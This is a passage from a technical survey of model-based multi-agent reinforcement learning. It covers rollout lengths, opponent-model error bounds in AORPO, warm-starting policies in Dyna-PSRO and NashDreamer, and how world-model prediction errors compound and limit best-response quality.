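The trainer could instead weight each stored state to correct for the change in policy, but Holeček and Lisý expect the weights to vary so much that learning would become very noisy. The same problem would affect PSRO, where the coplayers' strategies change in every round. MBPO does not need to account for it because its analysis assumes a single agent that observes the whole state. In games with hidden information, it is therefore safer to start trajectories at the beginning of the game, although this gives model errors the most time to accumulate.

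### How long a rollout runs

In *The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces*, Holland, Talvitie and Bowling (2018) found that predicting a single step at a time can make poor use of the model, even though small errors compound over long rollouts. They trained agents on six Atari games, allowing 100 predicted steps for every real one. The agents divided these steps in different ways, from 100 rollouts of one step to a single rollout of 100 steps. All rollouts started from recently visited states.

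The first experiments used an exact copy of the game as the model, to separate the effect of rollout length from the effect of prediction error. One-step rollouts did better than ordinary training on the same amount of real play. But in five of the six games, they had little advantage over an agent that had no model and made the same number of updates on its recorded data. One step was also the worst rollout length in every game, while longer rollouts approached the results of an agent with 100 times as much real play. This is probably because a single step from a familiar state produces data much like what the agent already has, while over several steps the current policy can reach situations the agent has not yet experienced.

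Holland and colleagues then replaced the exact copy with a neural network trained on expert play. They expected rollouts of intermediate length to work best, since longer ones would bring more new experience but also more error. Rollouts of more than one step again gave the most benefit. According to Smith and Wellman's summary, short rollouts from imperfect models were no better than further training on real data, but medium-length ones helped.

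MBPO's theory describes a similar trade-off. Let ε_m be the model's error per step under the current policy, and ε_π the difference between the current policy and the one that collected the data. Both are total variation distances, which measure the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. If γ is the discount factor and r_max the largest possible reward, Janner and colleagues prove that the real return is at least the return from branched rollouts minus a penalty, which simplifies to

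penalty = 2·r_max / (1 − γ) · [ γᵏ·ε_π / (1 − γ) + k·ε_m ].

The first term in the brackets comes from starting in states that an older policy reached, and it shrinks as the rollout gets longer. The second comes from model error and grows with every step. Extending a rollout from k to k + 1 steps lowers the penalty only if γᵏ·ε_π is greater than ε_m. For example, with γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best length is 69 steps if ε_m is 0.05 and 11 steps if ε_m is 0.09. If ε_m is 0.1 or more, the best length is zero, which means not using the model.

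Under an earlier version of their bound, the best rollout length was always zero. That version assumed that the model's error rises by twice the change in policy, so the harm from another step always outweighed the benefit. Janner and colleagues then measured how a trained model's error changed as the policy moved away from the data. The error rose, but more slowly for models trained on more data. This made the more favourable bound reasonable, although they used it to justify short rollouts in general, not to calculate a particular length.

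Later work has mostly kept rollouts short or made their length adjustable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes short rollouts from recorded states as a practical method, often with 5 to 20 times as many planned transitions as real ones in the training data. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* adjusts rollout length according to the model's estimated uncertainty. NashDreamer instead uses full-length rollouts, which are feasible because its test games are short.

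Full-length rollouts remain unreliable in longer games. Smith and Wellman tried using their Harvest models to fill in PSRO's payoff table without playing the real game, but prediction errors accumulated and made the payoffs too inaccurate to use. Planned experience from such models still helped to train policies, which real play can correct after planning. The payoff table came entirely from the model, so real play could not correct its errors.

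### Who plays the coplayers

A rollout needs an action from every player at every step. In PSRO, the trainer has all the coplayers' policies because it trained them in earlier rounds, so it can give each policy its predicted observation and compute its action. Smith and Wellman point out that this avoids building models of the coplayers, which would add more errors. NashDreamer can do the same because it trains both players.

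When the trainer does not control the coplayers, the learner may be able to see their actions in past games but not have the policies that produced them. It can then train an opponent model for each coplayer to predict that player's action from the current state. During a rollout, the opponent models choose the coplayers' actions and the world model predicts the result.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) extended MBPO in this way in *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts*. In the name of their method, AORPO, "opponent" means any other player, including a teammate. They separately count how many steps the learner needs to play in the real environment and how many times it needs to ask a coplayer what that player would do in a given state. They treat these questions as communication between the players. Opponent models reduce the number of questions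 but introduce additional errors.

### How opponent-model errors add up

The AORPO bound limits the difference between player i's return in the real game, η, and its return in branched rollouts, η_branch:

|η − η_branch| ≤ 2·r_max · [ k·ε_m + (k + 1)·Σⱼ εⱼ + γᵏ⁺¹·Δ·(1 + 1/(1 − γ)) ].

Here εⱼ is the largest error, over all states, in the opponent model for coplayer j, and Δ is the total change in all the players' policies since they collected the data. The other symbols mean the same as in MBPO, except that the proof multiplies returns by 1 − γ, which keeps them on the scale of a single reward.

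The first two terms come from errors in the planned steps. The world model may predict a different next state from the real game, or any of the opponent models may produce a different action from the real coplayer's. The chances of these errors add up across players and steps. A rollout with k transitions visits k + 1 states, and the coplayers act in each of them, so the opponent models' errors count k + 1 times. The last term accounts for starting from old states, and includes changes in the coplayers' policies as well as the learner's own.

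Suppose that r_max is 1, a rollout has five steps and the dynamics error is 0.01. The learner's model of coplayer A has an error of 0.02, and its model of coplayer B has an error of 0.10. Inside the brackets, the dynamics contribute 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, while the opponent models contribute 6 × (0.02 + 0.10) = 0.72. Most of the total comes from the model of B. If the trainer had the coplayers' real policies, the 0.72 would disappear.

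Even without the last term, the bound in this example is 2 × 0.77 = 1.54, and two returns on this scale can differ by at most 2. The bound is therefore little help in predicting how well the policy will do, but it is useful for identifying which errors deserve attention.

### A separate rollout length for each coplayer

If all opponent models had to run for the same number of steps, the trainer would face a poor choice. Short rollouts would waste the accurate model of A, and long ones would rely too heavily on the poor model of B. AORPO avoids this by using each opponent model for a different number of steps:

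nⱼ = ⌊ k · (smallest opponent-model error) / εⱼ ⌋.

The brackets mean rounding down. After nⱼ steps, the learner sends each remaining predicted state in the rollout to the real coplayer j and uses the action j chooses. In the example, A's model chooses all five of A's actions. B's model chooses only the first of B's, since 5 × 0.02 / 0.10 = 1, and the real B chooses the other four. By Zhang and colleagues' estimate, the opponent models' contribution falls from 0.72 to 6 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.32.

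This estimate is somewhat optimistic. If B's model makes a mistake in the first step, the rollout enters a state that the real game would not have reached, and it may stay off course after the real B takes over.

The error that AORPO measures in practice also differs from the one in the bound. For games with a fixed list of actions, AORPO samples an action from the opponent model and counts how often the sample differs from the recorded action. If a player chooses uniformly between rock, paper and scissors, even a perfect model of that player would be wrong two thirds of the time. The rule would then use the perfect model for fewer steps because the player is unpredictable. This matters in competitive games, where good strategies often require randomness.

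The learner also needs the other players to report how they would act in imagined states. Teammates may do this, but rivals have no reason to. In their competitive experiments, Zhang and colleagues let the learner query only its own team and used opponent models for all other players throughout the rollout.

### What the AORPO experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested AORPO mainly in small simulated worlds where players move towards landmarks, communicate or chase one another. Each episode lasted 25 steps. They lengthened the rollouts as the models improved. In a navigation task with three players, for example, rollouts were one step long until the 15th round of training, then grew gradually to six steps by the 100th.

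The AORPO paper measures compounding error as the squared distance between a real and a planned trajectory that start from the same state, averaged over the rollout. Using a separate rollout length for each opponent model, as AORPO does, gave a lower error than using opponent models throughout, and required fewer interactions between players than querying the real coplayers every time. In the navigation task, AORPO also matched the performance of always querying the real coplayers, with fewer interactions in total. Using only opponent models lowered performance. Querying real coplayers thus seems to have sped up learning enough to make up for the extra interactions it required.

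In two cooperative tasks with complicated physics, AORPO matched the final performance of model-free methods with fewer steps in the real environment. In a third, where the physics was simple but the players had different roles and actions, it needed fewer interactions between players.

The learner can use its opponent models at the start of a rollout and query the real coplayers afterwards, or do the reverse. Policies learned more efficiently with the models first, in rollouts of both 10 and 20 steps. This was surprising because using the models last should in theory reduce compounding error, since late mistakes have less time to spread. The measured error was indeed lower with the models last for rollouts of more than 15 steps, and about the same for shorter ones.

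Zhang and colleagues tentatively suggest that the opponent models are least useful late in a rollout, when the predicted states are already unrealistic and the models respond to them badly. In their account, real coplayers at least show the learner how others would react in those states. If this explanation is right, the rollouts with the lowest prediction error are not always the best ones for training.

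On the competitive tasks, AORPO was compared with MASAC, the model-free algorithm it uses to update its policies. The score is the reward of the players called agents minus that of their adversaries, so a higher score is better for the agents and worse for the adversaries.

| Task | Adversaries trained with | Score of MASAC agents | Score of AORPO agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-away | MASAC | −6.68 | −6.28 |
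| Keep-away | AORPO | −8.31 | −7.65 |
| Physical deception | MASAC | 19.64 | 32.49 |
| Physical deception | AORPO | 16.36 | 20.89 |
| Predator-prey | MASAC | −74.93 | −25.69 |
| Predator-prey | AORPO | −47.79 | −45.70 |

AORPO agents scored higher than MASAC agents in all six comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. AORPO adversaries were also usually stronger, but in predator-prey they did worse than MASAC adversaries against MASAC agents. These results support training with learned opponent models, but they are weaker evidence for giving each coplayer its own rollout length. Keep-away has only one agent and one adversary, so the learner has no teammate to query and the opponent model generates the other player's actions for the whole rollout.

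Zhang and colleagues also prove that an idealised form of AORPO converges to the values of a Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes that the world model and opponent models eventually become exact, and that every combination of state and actions occurs infinitely often. It also requires that, at each state, every equilibrium be either the best outcome for all players or a saddle point, and that all equilibria have the same value. Many general-sum games don't meet this last condition. It is also hard to make an opponent model exact while the coplayer is still learning.

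## Warm-starting the model and the policy

An untrained world model predicts almost nothing correctly, so a policy that practises inside it learns from noise. A new policy also plays badly at first and uses up real experience while learning the basics. Dyna-PSRO addresses the first problem with *model warm-up*, which trains the world model for a set number of updates before any policy learns from it. It addresses the second with a *policy warm start*, which trains a new policy on planned experience alone before it plays the real game. Dyna-PSRO needs to warm up the model only once, and can then use the same model to warm-start each new policy that PSRO creates in every round.

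"Warm-start" has another meaning in work on language-model agents. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) uses it for methods that first train a language model to predict the results of actions and then train the same network to choose actions, so what the network learned about the world stays in its weights. In Dyna-PSRO, the world model and the policy are separate networks, and background planning passes knowledge between them only as planned experience.

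### When policies start to use the model

Dyna-PSRO trains its first best responses on real play only, as ordinary PSRO would. Smith and Wellman then pause policy training and update the world model 1 million times on the games recorded so far. From the second round on, policy training, model training and planning run at the same time. The model keeps training on new games, and the processes that generate planned experience regularly load its latest weights.

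The pause takes computing time but no real play. It is long compared with policy training, in which each response gets only 10,000 updates from real play. It cannot fill gaps in the data, which at this point covers only the starting policies and the first responses to them.

Throughout training, NashDreamer plays 64 complete real games at every gradient step, trains the world model on them and updates the policies. The policies learn only from real games during warm-up, and from both real and planned games afterwards. Holeček and Lisý set the warm-up to 1,000 steps for Leduc poker and five-card Goofspiel, and to 2,000 for 13-card Goofspiel, Battleship and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, a version of noughts and crosses in which the players cannot see each other's marks. Each run lasts 30,000 steps, so warm-up takes between 3% and 7% of it, or 64,000 to 128,000 real games. A longer warm-up therefore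 requires more real games before planned games can start to reduce the number needed.

Holeček and Lisý describe warm-up as a way to stabilise training. Their theory does not require it, and they think it would make as much sense for a single agent. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy in the direction that raises its expected return, are not designed for a task that keeps changing. A game already changes as the opponent learns. A world model adds another source of change, and its predictions shift fastest at the start of training. NashDreamer also initialises its reward predictor and value function to predict exactly zero, so that large arbitrary guesses do not distort the first planned returns.

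In five-card Goofspiel, 1,000 warm-up steps were enough to remove the model's worst errors. The average observation error over a rollout fell from about 4.4 to 0.25, and the reward error fell to about 0.04. The policies therefore started to use a model that was good but still improving. Holeček and Lisý's proof that NashDreamer reaches a Nash equilibrium requires a model that has finished learning and stays fixed while the policies train. Warm-up only brings the method closer to that condition.

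A system can also finish training the model before reinforcement learning begins. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) does this for a single agent. Its system trains a world model on recorded video and actions, then trains a policy to imitate the recorded behaviour, and finally improves that policy with reinforcement learning entirely inside the model. Holeček and Lisý decided against this approach for competitive games. They argue that the policies would overfit to the opponents in the recordings and that the method would need a prohibitively large dataset.

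### How long the model warm-up should last

Holeček and Lisý tested different warm-up lengths in Leduc poker with two algorithms for updating the policies. Both algorithms restrain how the policies change, because without some restraint, two learning policies in a zero-sum game can cycle indefinitely instead of converging. Regularized Nash Dynamics (RNaD) subtracts a penalty from the reward when a policy moves away from a reference policy, and periodically replaces the reference with the current policy. Magnetic Mirror Descent (MMD) instead builds the restraint into the policy update, which pulls the policy towards a fixed reference, here uniformly random play, and limits how far the policy can move in each step.

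They tried warm-ups of 0, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 steps, with 10 random seeds each. They limited the runs to 6,000 steps because they expected the largest effect early in training. They also used loss weights tuned for Leduc, since the default settings had produced a faulty model of the card deal.

NashConv spiked early in training with MMD when the warm-up was 0 or 250 steps. RNaD was largely unaffected, apart from a slight early spike with a warm-up of 500 steps. That spike may well be due to chance, since the two shorter warm-ups did not cause one. After the first 1,000 steps, the length of the warm-up made little difference with either algorithm.

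MMD may be more sensitive because it makes seven passes over each batch of games, so poor planned games can change its policy quickly. Its fast learning also limits what planned experience can add. In the small games, MMD has largely converged by the end of the standard warm-up, before the first planned game.

The sweep is reassuring about Leduc, but Leduc is an easy case because its games last at most eight steps, which gives prediction errors little time to compound. An untrained model could do more damage in a game with hundreds of steps. NashDreamer also gradually raises its learning rate, which controls the size of each update, over the first 1,000 steps, and this probably softens the effect of bad early predictions. The sweep doesn't help to choose a warm-up for Dyna-PSRO, where Smith and Wellman used 1 million updates throughout.

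### Training a Harvest policy on planned experience first

Smith and Wellman trained best responses in Harvest with and without a policy warm start to see whether it helped. The coplayer was the PSRO policy held out of their world models' training data, so the experiment tested whether what the models had learned about the rules would carry over to a new coplayer.

The baseline policy learned from real play only. It made 10,000 updates, each on 128 experiences of 20 transitions. The warm-started policy first made 10,000 updates on planned experience, then switched to real play and trained the same way as the baseline. Both runs used five random seeds.

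The baseline finished with a return of 23.00 ± 4.01 (95% confidence interval). The warm-started policy reached 31.17 ± 0.25, which is about eight more apples per episode, or a 36% increase. It also improved sooner and varied much less between seeds. Its return inside the model differed considerably from its return in the real game, but what it learned in the model was still useful.

### Adding search during training

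Smith and Wellman then added decision-time planning. Each policy network includes a value function, which estimates the future return from the current state. At each step of the real training games, the learner considered three actions, used the world model to predict the state that would follow each one, and chose the action whose predicted state had the highest value. It did not plan this way in the evaluation games, so planning could raise the final score only by giving the policy better training experience.

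They combined search with two forms of background planning, the policy warm start and concurrent planning. In concurrent planning, 32 of the 128 sequences in every training batch are planned experience from the model, and the other 96 come from the real game. This is meant to let the planned games follow the policy's current behaviour without using more real play.

They ran the experiments with one of their better Harvest models and again with one that predicted the game poorly. The table gives the final returns. The baseline does not use a model, so it has only one result.

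| Training method | Return with the good model | Return with the poor model |
|---|---|---|
| Real play only | 23.00 ± 4.01 | – |
| Warm start | 31.17 ± 0.25 | 26.05 ± 1.32 |
| Search | 9.98 ± 7.60 | 6.29 ± 5.12 |
| Search and concurrent planning | 12.42 ± 3.97 | 3.64 ± 0.26 |
| Search and warm start | 44.11 ± 2.81 | 20.98 ± 9.76 |
| Search, warm start and concurrent planning | 44.31 ± 2.56 | 33.07 ± 7.67 |

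With the good model, search alone cut the return to less than half of the baseline's, but the same search nearly doubled the return after a warm start. Concurrent planning did not measurably change the final return in either case, although Smith and Wellman saw slightly steadier training with it.

These returns also give a lower bound on regret. Since one policy averages 44.31 against this coplayer, the baseline's regret is at least 21.31. Ordinary reinforcement learning was still far from a best response after more than a million experiences. Even the policy with a warm start but no search had a regret of at least 13.14.

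### Why search fails without a warm start

Smith and Wellman suggest that the cause is the value function. When a policy is trained only on real play, its value function is not trained on predicted states, which may contain errors that no real state would. Search compares the value estimates of these predicted states. The warm start trains the value function on them before search begins, so its estimates can be more useful from the first real game.

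Suppose a player can expect to collect 6 more apples after moving left, 5 after moving right and 4 after staying still. If the value function wrongly scores the predicted states 3, 7 and 5, search sends the player right. The player collects one fewer apple on average, and the policy then learns from a game that includes the worse move. Repeated mistakes like this can keep the policy from ever gathering good examples. Recovery may be harder late in training because the learning rate falls almost to zero over the 10,000 updates, which leaves the policy less able to change.

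The results only partly fit this explanation. Concurrent planning also trains the value function on predicted states, starting with the first update, but without a warm start it left the return at 12.42, with an interval that overlaps that of search alone. Some exposure to predicted states is evidently not enough. The exposure may have to come before search starts to choose actions, or there may have to be more of it. A warm start provides 1.28 million planned experiences, while concurrent planning provides 320,000 over 10,000 updates.

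Another, simpler explanation is that the value function is wrong about real states as well as predicted ones at the start of training, so search has no reliable values to compare. A warm start provides both a trained value function and a reasonably good policy, and either might account for the improvement. An experiment could separate the explanations by training the policy and value function on real games before turning on search. If that worked as well as the warm start, training on predicted states would not be essential.

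The single-agent method in *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) similarly trains its value function on real experience before using it to guide the policy, and keeps the policy and world model fixed in the meantime. The stated reason is that early policy updates would otherwise depend on value estimates not yet fitted to real returns. This is closer to the simpler explanation, but the method was built for a different kind of agent and does not settle what happened in Harvest.

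### What a poor model changes

With the poor model, a warm start without search gave a return of 26.05 ± 1.32. This is above the baseline's average, but the intervals overlap, so the gain may not be real. The warm start did no visible harm, and the ten thousand updates of real play that followed gave the policy time to unlearn errors it had learned from the model.

Search depended much more on the quality of the model. Adding it to a warm start raised the average return by about 13 apples with the good model but lowered it by about 5 with the poor one, and the poor model's results varied widely between seeds. Search uses the model's predictions throughout real training, so the model's errors continue to affect the policy after the warm start ends.

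Concurrent planning mattered more here. It raised the average from 20.98 to 33.07 when the policy had both search and a warm start. Smith and Wellman call this a measurable improvement, but the intervals run from 11.2 to 30.7 and from 25.4 to 40.7, so five seeds leave a good deal of doubt. (An appendix to the 2023 version gives the second result as 33.07 ± 6.76, which makes little difference.)

If the effect is real, it fits the idea that the value function needs training on predicted states. After a warm start without concurrent planning, the value function trains only on real states, but search still uses it to evaluate predicted ones. This hardly matters when the model is good, because its predictions look much like real states. If the model is poor, the value function may gradually become less accurate on its predictions. Concurrent planning would prevent this by continuing to train the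 value function on predicted states.

Smith and Wellman conclude that planning is unlikely to harm the training of a response when "applied effectively". The qualification is important because in all four runs that used search without a warm start, the average return was far below that of ordinary training, even with the good model.

### Is the comparison fair?

Smith and Wellman count only the real experience that each policy uses in its own training, and by that count the baseline and the warm-started policy use the same amount. But the warm-started policy received 20,000 updates in total, twice as many as the baseline, so some of its advantage could come from the extra training.

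A fairer baseline would train for another 10,000 updates on its recorded real games. Such a control can change the conclusion, as it largely did for one-step planning in Holland and colleagues' Atari experiments. Holeček and Lisý's tests of NashDreamer included a baseline that replays old games, but the Harvest experiments did not.

The poor model partly controls for the extra training, because its warm start used the same number of extra updates as the good model's. It raised the average return by 3.05, compared with 8.17 for the good model. The difference of about 5 apples must come from the quality of the planned experience. The other 3 can't be credited entirely to extra training, because a policy may learn something useful even from a poor model, and the model's errors may also cancel some of the benefit.

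The comparison also leaves out the real games that trained the world model. This cost is easy to estimate:

- The model's dataset contained 1 million transitions. At 20 transitions per experience, that is 50,000 experiences.
- The baseline used 10,000 updates of 128 experiences, or 1.28 million experiences.

The omitted data therefore amounts to about 3.9% of the baseline's real experience. With that much more data, the baseline could train for about 390 more updates, which seems very unlikely to close a gap of 8 apples, let alone 21. If several responses shared the model, each one's share of this data would be smaller.

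Training the policies that played those games took even more uncounted experience. Most of the recorded games involved at least one policy that PSRO had already trained. If training one such policy takes about as much real play as the baseline did, two would need about 2.56 million experiences, twice as many as the baseline. Someone who wanted only a single best response would have little reason to start this way, but PSRO needs the earlier policies anyway. The full Dyna-PSRO runs avoid this undercounting because their model starts untrained and learns only from games that count towards the total.

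Generating planned experience also takes computation. A warm start of 1.28 million sequences requires about 25.6 million predicted steps for each new policy. Smith and Wellman acknowledge that their model is slow because it predicts complete observations. They accept this because they assume that real play uses the most resources. If the real game is a fast simulator, a policy could train on more real play instead.

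All these results come from one game and one coplayer policy, and Smith and Wellman warn against giving much weight to the size of the gains. They also did not test concurrent planning without search, so its separate effect is unknown. The most consistent result is the benefit of warm-starting a policy before search, which appears with both models, with and without concurrent planning.

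## How prediction error limits the quality of a best response

Unlike a warm-started policy, a policy trained only inside the world model does not go on to train in the real game, where it could correct what it learned from the model's mistakes. Its quality depends on how closely returns in the model match returns in the game, and small errors at each step can add up to a large error in the return.

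### How errors compound

Suppose a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake makes the rest of the rollout wrong. The probability that the rollout is still correct after t steps is then 0.99ᵗ.

| Steps | Chance that the rollout is still correct |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.818 |
| 100 | 0.366 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 |

A Harvest episode lasts up to 100 steps, so almost two thirds of full-length rollouts would contain a mistake. Over 1,000 steps, only about one rollout in 23,000 would stay correct.

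*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves a formal version of this calculation. It compares the probabilities of the states that the same policy reaches in the real environment and in the model. If the total variation distance between the two is at most δ for a single step from any state, the distributions still share at least (1 − δ)ᵗ of their probability after t steps, so the distance between them is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses a simpler argument that adds up the errors from each step and caps the total at 1. With δ = 0.01, the two bounds are similar after 20 steps, at 0.18 and 0.20. After 100 steps, Lobel and Parr's bound is 0.63, while the simpler bound is 1 and gives no information, because the distance can never exceed 1.

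Real rollouts can do better than this, because some mistakes don't matter and others disappear. If the model misplaces an apple that nobody was going to pick, the error may not affect the rest of the rollout. But the figure of 0.99 may be too optimistic. Developers usually measure accuracy on recorded states, and a rollout that has gone wrong can reach states that never occur in the game. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) calls these "fake" inputs. The model was not trained on them, so its next prediction may be worse than its test accuracy suggests.

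Earlier mistakes can also affect more of the rollout. In the same paper's bound on the error in the return, a mistake at step h of an H-step rollout counts H − h times. In a 100-step rollout, a mistake at step 1 counts 99 times and the same mistake at step 90 counts 10 times.

### Errors that grow or fade

So far, a prediction has been either right or wrong, but in many games it can also be slightly off, for example when a car is a few centimetres from its predicted position. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) measures such errors with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Suppose an object jumps left or right at random by a distance c₁, and the model predicts jumps of c₂. The total variation distance is 1 whenever c₁ and c₂ differ, even if they are very close,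 while the Wasserstein distance is |c₁ − c₂|.

The growth of these errors depends on the Lipschitz constant K, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. If K is 2, states that are 0.1 apart can lead to states at most 0.2 apart. For a fixed sequence of actions and a one-step error of at most Δ, the error after n steps satisfies

error(n) ≤ Δ · (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

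Each step multiplies the existing error by up to K and adds up to Δ of its own. The model and the real game each have a Lipschitz constant, and the bound uses the smaller one. With Δ = 0.01, it gives these limits:

| K | After 20 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.088 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.57 | 1,378 |

The same one-step error can therefore be harmless in one game and ruinous in another.

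A policy chooses its actions in response to the predicted states, so its own sensitivity matters too. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, include this in a bound for a single agent with deterministic dynamics:

error in return ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + γ·L_r·(1 + L_π)·ε_dyn / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ·L_f·(1 + L_π))].

Here ε_rew and ε_dyn are the largest one-step errors in the reward and the next state, and L_r, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the reward, the dynamics and the policy. The bound applies only if γ·L_f·(1 + L_π) is below 1. For example, with γ = 0.9, L_f = 0.5, L_r = 1 and ε_dyn = 0.01, the dynamics term is 0.42 for a policy with L_π = 0.5 and 1.8 for a more reactive policy with L_π = 1. In a game, fixed coplayers are part of the dynamics, so a coplayer that reacts sharply to small differences would raise L_f.

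Such bounds describe the worst case and usually overstate the error. Timor and colleagues' bound held on all 525 small test problems they tried, which were of two kinds. At the median, it was about 29 times the actual error for one kind and 286 times for the other. But each kind included a problem whose error came within about 0.1% of the bound, so a much smaller bound would not have held for every problem.

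Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, found a similar gap when they modelled seven kinds of network. They estimated K at about 225 for a network in which every node connects to every other, yet this network had the lowest median error after 32 steps. All three runs diverged in another network, where they estimated K at about 24. Errors can therefore grow quickly when K is above 1, but they don't always do so.

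### Why theory is more optimistic than practice

World models have a poor reputation for compounding error. In *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang (2024) points out that the theory is more favourable. The standard result, called the simulation lemma, limits the error in a policy's predicted return:

error in return ≤ V_max / (1 − γ) · (average one-step error).

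V_max is the largest possible return, and the average is over the states the policy visits and the actions it takes in the real environment. The factor 1 / (1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. It is 10 when the discount γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

As a share of V_max, the error grows only linearly with the horizon. (*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the growth as quadratic because V_max also grows with the horizon.) Jiang notes that linear growth is the best one can hope for in general, and that the guarantees for popular model-free methods are often worse. But the guarantee is useful only if the average one-step error is small on the states the new policy visits, which ordinary training doesn't ensure.

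The choice of loss is one reason models predict impossible states. Many models output a single next state and are trained to reduce its squared distance from the real one, but a prediction can be close to the real state and still be impossible. If a ball is equally likely to bounce left or right, the image with the lowest expected squared error shows two faint balls. Jiang cites a 2017 study by Talvitie in which models of raw pixels easily generated configurations that the real system could never produce.

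A small distance between the predicted and true states is good enough if nearby states have similar values. This is often true of physical control tasks. In a card game, however, a picture of a queen may differ from a picture of a king by only a few pixels, and that difference may decide who wins the pot.

Cross-entropy, which Smith and Wellman use for Harvest, is closer to what the theory requires. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation error to √(x/2), where x is the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 therefore requires x to be no more than 0.0002. A deterministic model cannot achieve this where the game involves chance. If an apple regrows half the time, a model that always predicts the same outcome has an error of 0.5 for that event, however long it trains.

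Training also averages the model's error over recorded transitions. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that these may not match the transitions the current policy encounters. If a new policy visits some situations 20 times as often as the recorded games do, the model's average error under that policy can be up to 20 times its average on the recorded data. An average of 0.01 could then become 0.2, before any errors compound.

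### The loss from training in the model

Prediction errors limit how good a response can be. While a new policy trains, its coplayers keep their strategies fixed, so the learner can treat them as part of the environment and faces a single-agent problem. Let U(π) be the real expected return of policy π against these coplayers, and Û(π) its expected return in the model. Let e be the largest difference between U(π) and Û(π) over all policies. This difference includes errors from coplayers acting on wrong predictions, and errors from opponent models if the trainer uses them.

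Suppose that π* is the best response in the real game and π̂ is the best response in the model. Lobel and Parr give a short derivation of the loss from using π̂:

U(π*) − U(π̂) = [U(π*) − Û(π*)] + [Û(π*) − Û(π̂)] + [Û(π̂) − U(π̂)] ≤ e + 0 + e = 2e.

The middle bracket cannot be positive because π̂ has the highest return in the model, so the loss is at most 2e, twice the worst error in estimated return. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, even inside the model. If the trained policy's return in the model is up to d below the optimum, the limit becomes 2e + d. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this version of the limit.

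Only the errors for π* and π̂ appear in the derivation, but nobody knows in advance which policies these will be. The average error over all policies is a poor substitute. Suppose a model overestimates the return of one policy in a thousand by 10 apples and is exact for all the others. Its average error is 0.01 apples, but training searches for the highest predicted return and may well select that policy. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) treats compounding error as a decision-making problem for this reason, and finds that existing remedies help but do not eliminate it.

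A small error can change the learner's choice without reducing its reward much. In the table below, a player can go left or right to collect apples, and the model's estimate for each direction is wrong by 0.1 apples.

| Real return, left | Real return, right | Model, left | Model, right | Choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.0 | Left | 0.1 |
| 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.1 | Either | 0 or 0.2 |
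| 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 | Right | 0 |

In the first row, the model ranks the two actions in the wrong order, but their real values are so close that the learner loses only 0.1. In the second row, the loss can reach the full 2e if the learner breaks the tie in favor of the worse action. When the real gap is greater than 2e, as in the third row, the error cannot change the choice.

Zhu and colleagues prove that arbitrarily small errors in the predicted transitions can reverse the ranking of two actions. They also show that a model can be wrong about every next state and still predict every policy's return exactly. For example, a Harvest model that predicted the wrong wall colour would get every image wrong, but a policy that ignored colour would collect just as many apples. Prediction accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the affected decisions matter.

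### A good response can still be exploitable

The limit of 2e applies only against the coplayers the learner trained with. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock does as well as any other strategy against an opponent who chooses uniformly, so it is a best response. But an opponent who switches to paper wins every round, so NashConv is 1. It would be 0 if both players chose uniformly.

Model error doesn't cause this problem. Even with a perfect world model, which would correctly predict that all three actions are equally good, training could still settle on rock. A slightly wrong model might rate rock higher than the other two, but the result would be no worse.

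PSRO can mix an exploitable response with other policies, but it needs to find a profitable response whenever one exists. Suppose that player i's new response gains gᵢ over its current strategy in real games, and that the model's worst error in estimating this player's return is eᵢ. The true best response can earn at most 2eᵢ more than the new one, so

regretᵢ ≤ gᵢ + 2eᵢ.

If no player's new response gains anything, PSRO can stop, but NashConv could still be as high as the sum of 2eᵢ over the players. With two players and an error of half an apple each, NashConv could be as high as 2 apples when PSRO stops. This calculation assumes that the responses train entirely inside the model, unlike those in Dyna-PSRO.

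### Equilibria of an approximate game

A method could also solve the whole game inside the model, without checking its responses or payoffs in real play. Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan (2021), in *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games*, prove that an equilibrium of an approximate game is an approximate equilibrium of the true one. They measure the approximation with two numbers:

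- The reward error ε is the largest difference between a real and a predicted reward, over all players, states and joint actions.
- The transition error δ is the largest distance between the real and predicted probabilities of the next state, over all states and joint actions.

If δ is a total variation distance, then at any equilibrium of the approximate game, player i's regret in the true game is at most

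2 · [ε + γ·δ·span(r̂ᵢ) / (1 − γ)],

where span(r̂ᵢ) is the difference between the player's largest and smallest rewards in the model. As in the AORPO bound, a factor of 1 − γ keeps returns on the scale of a single reward. If the solver finds only an approximate equilibrium of the model, its remaining regret there adds to the bound.

The proof reduces the game to single-agent problems:

1. Take an equilibrium of the approximate game, choose one player, and fix the strategies of all the others. That player now faces a single-agent problem in each game.
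2. The rewards and transitions in these problems are averages over the coplayers' actions. Since no joint action has an error above ε or δ, the averages don't either.
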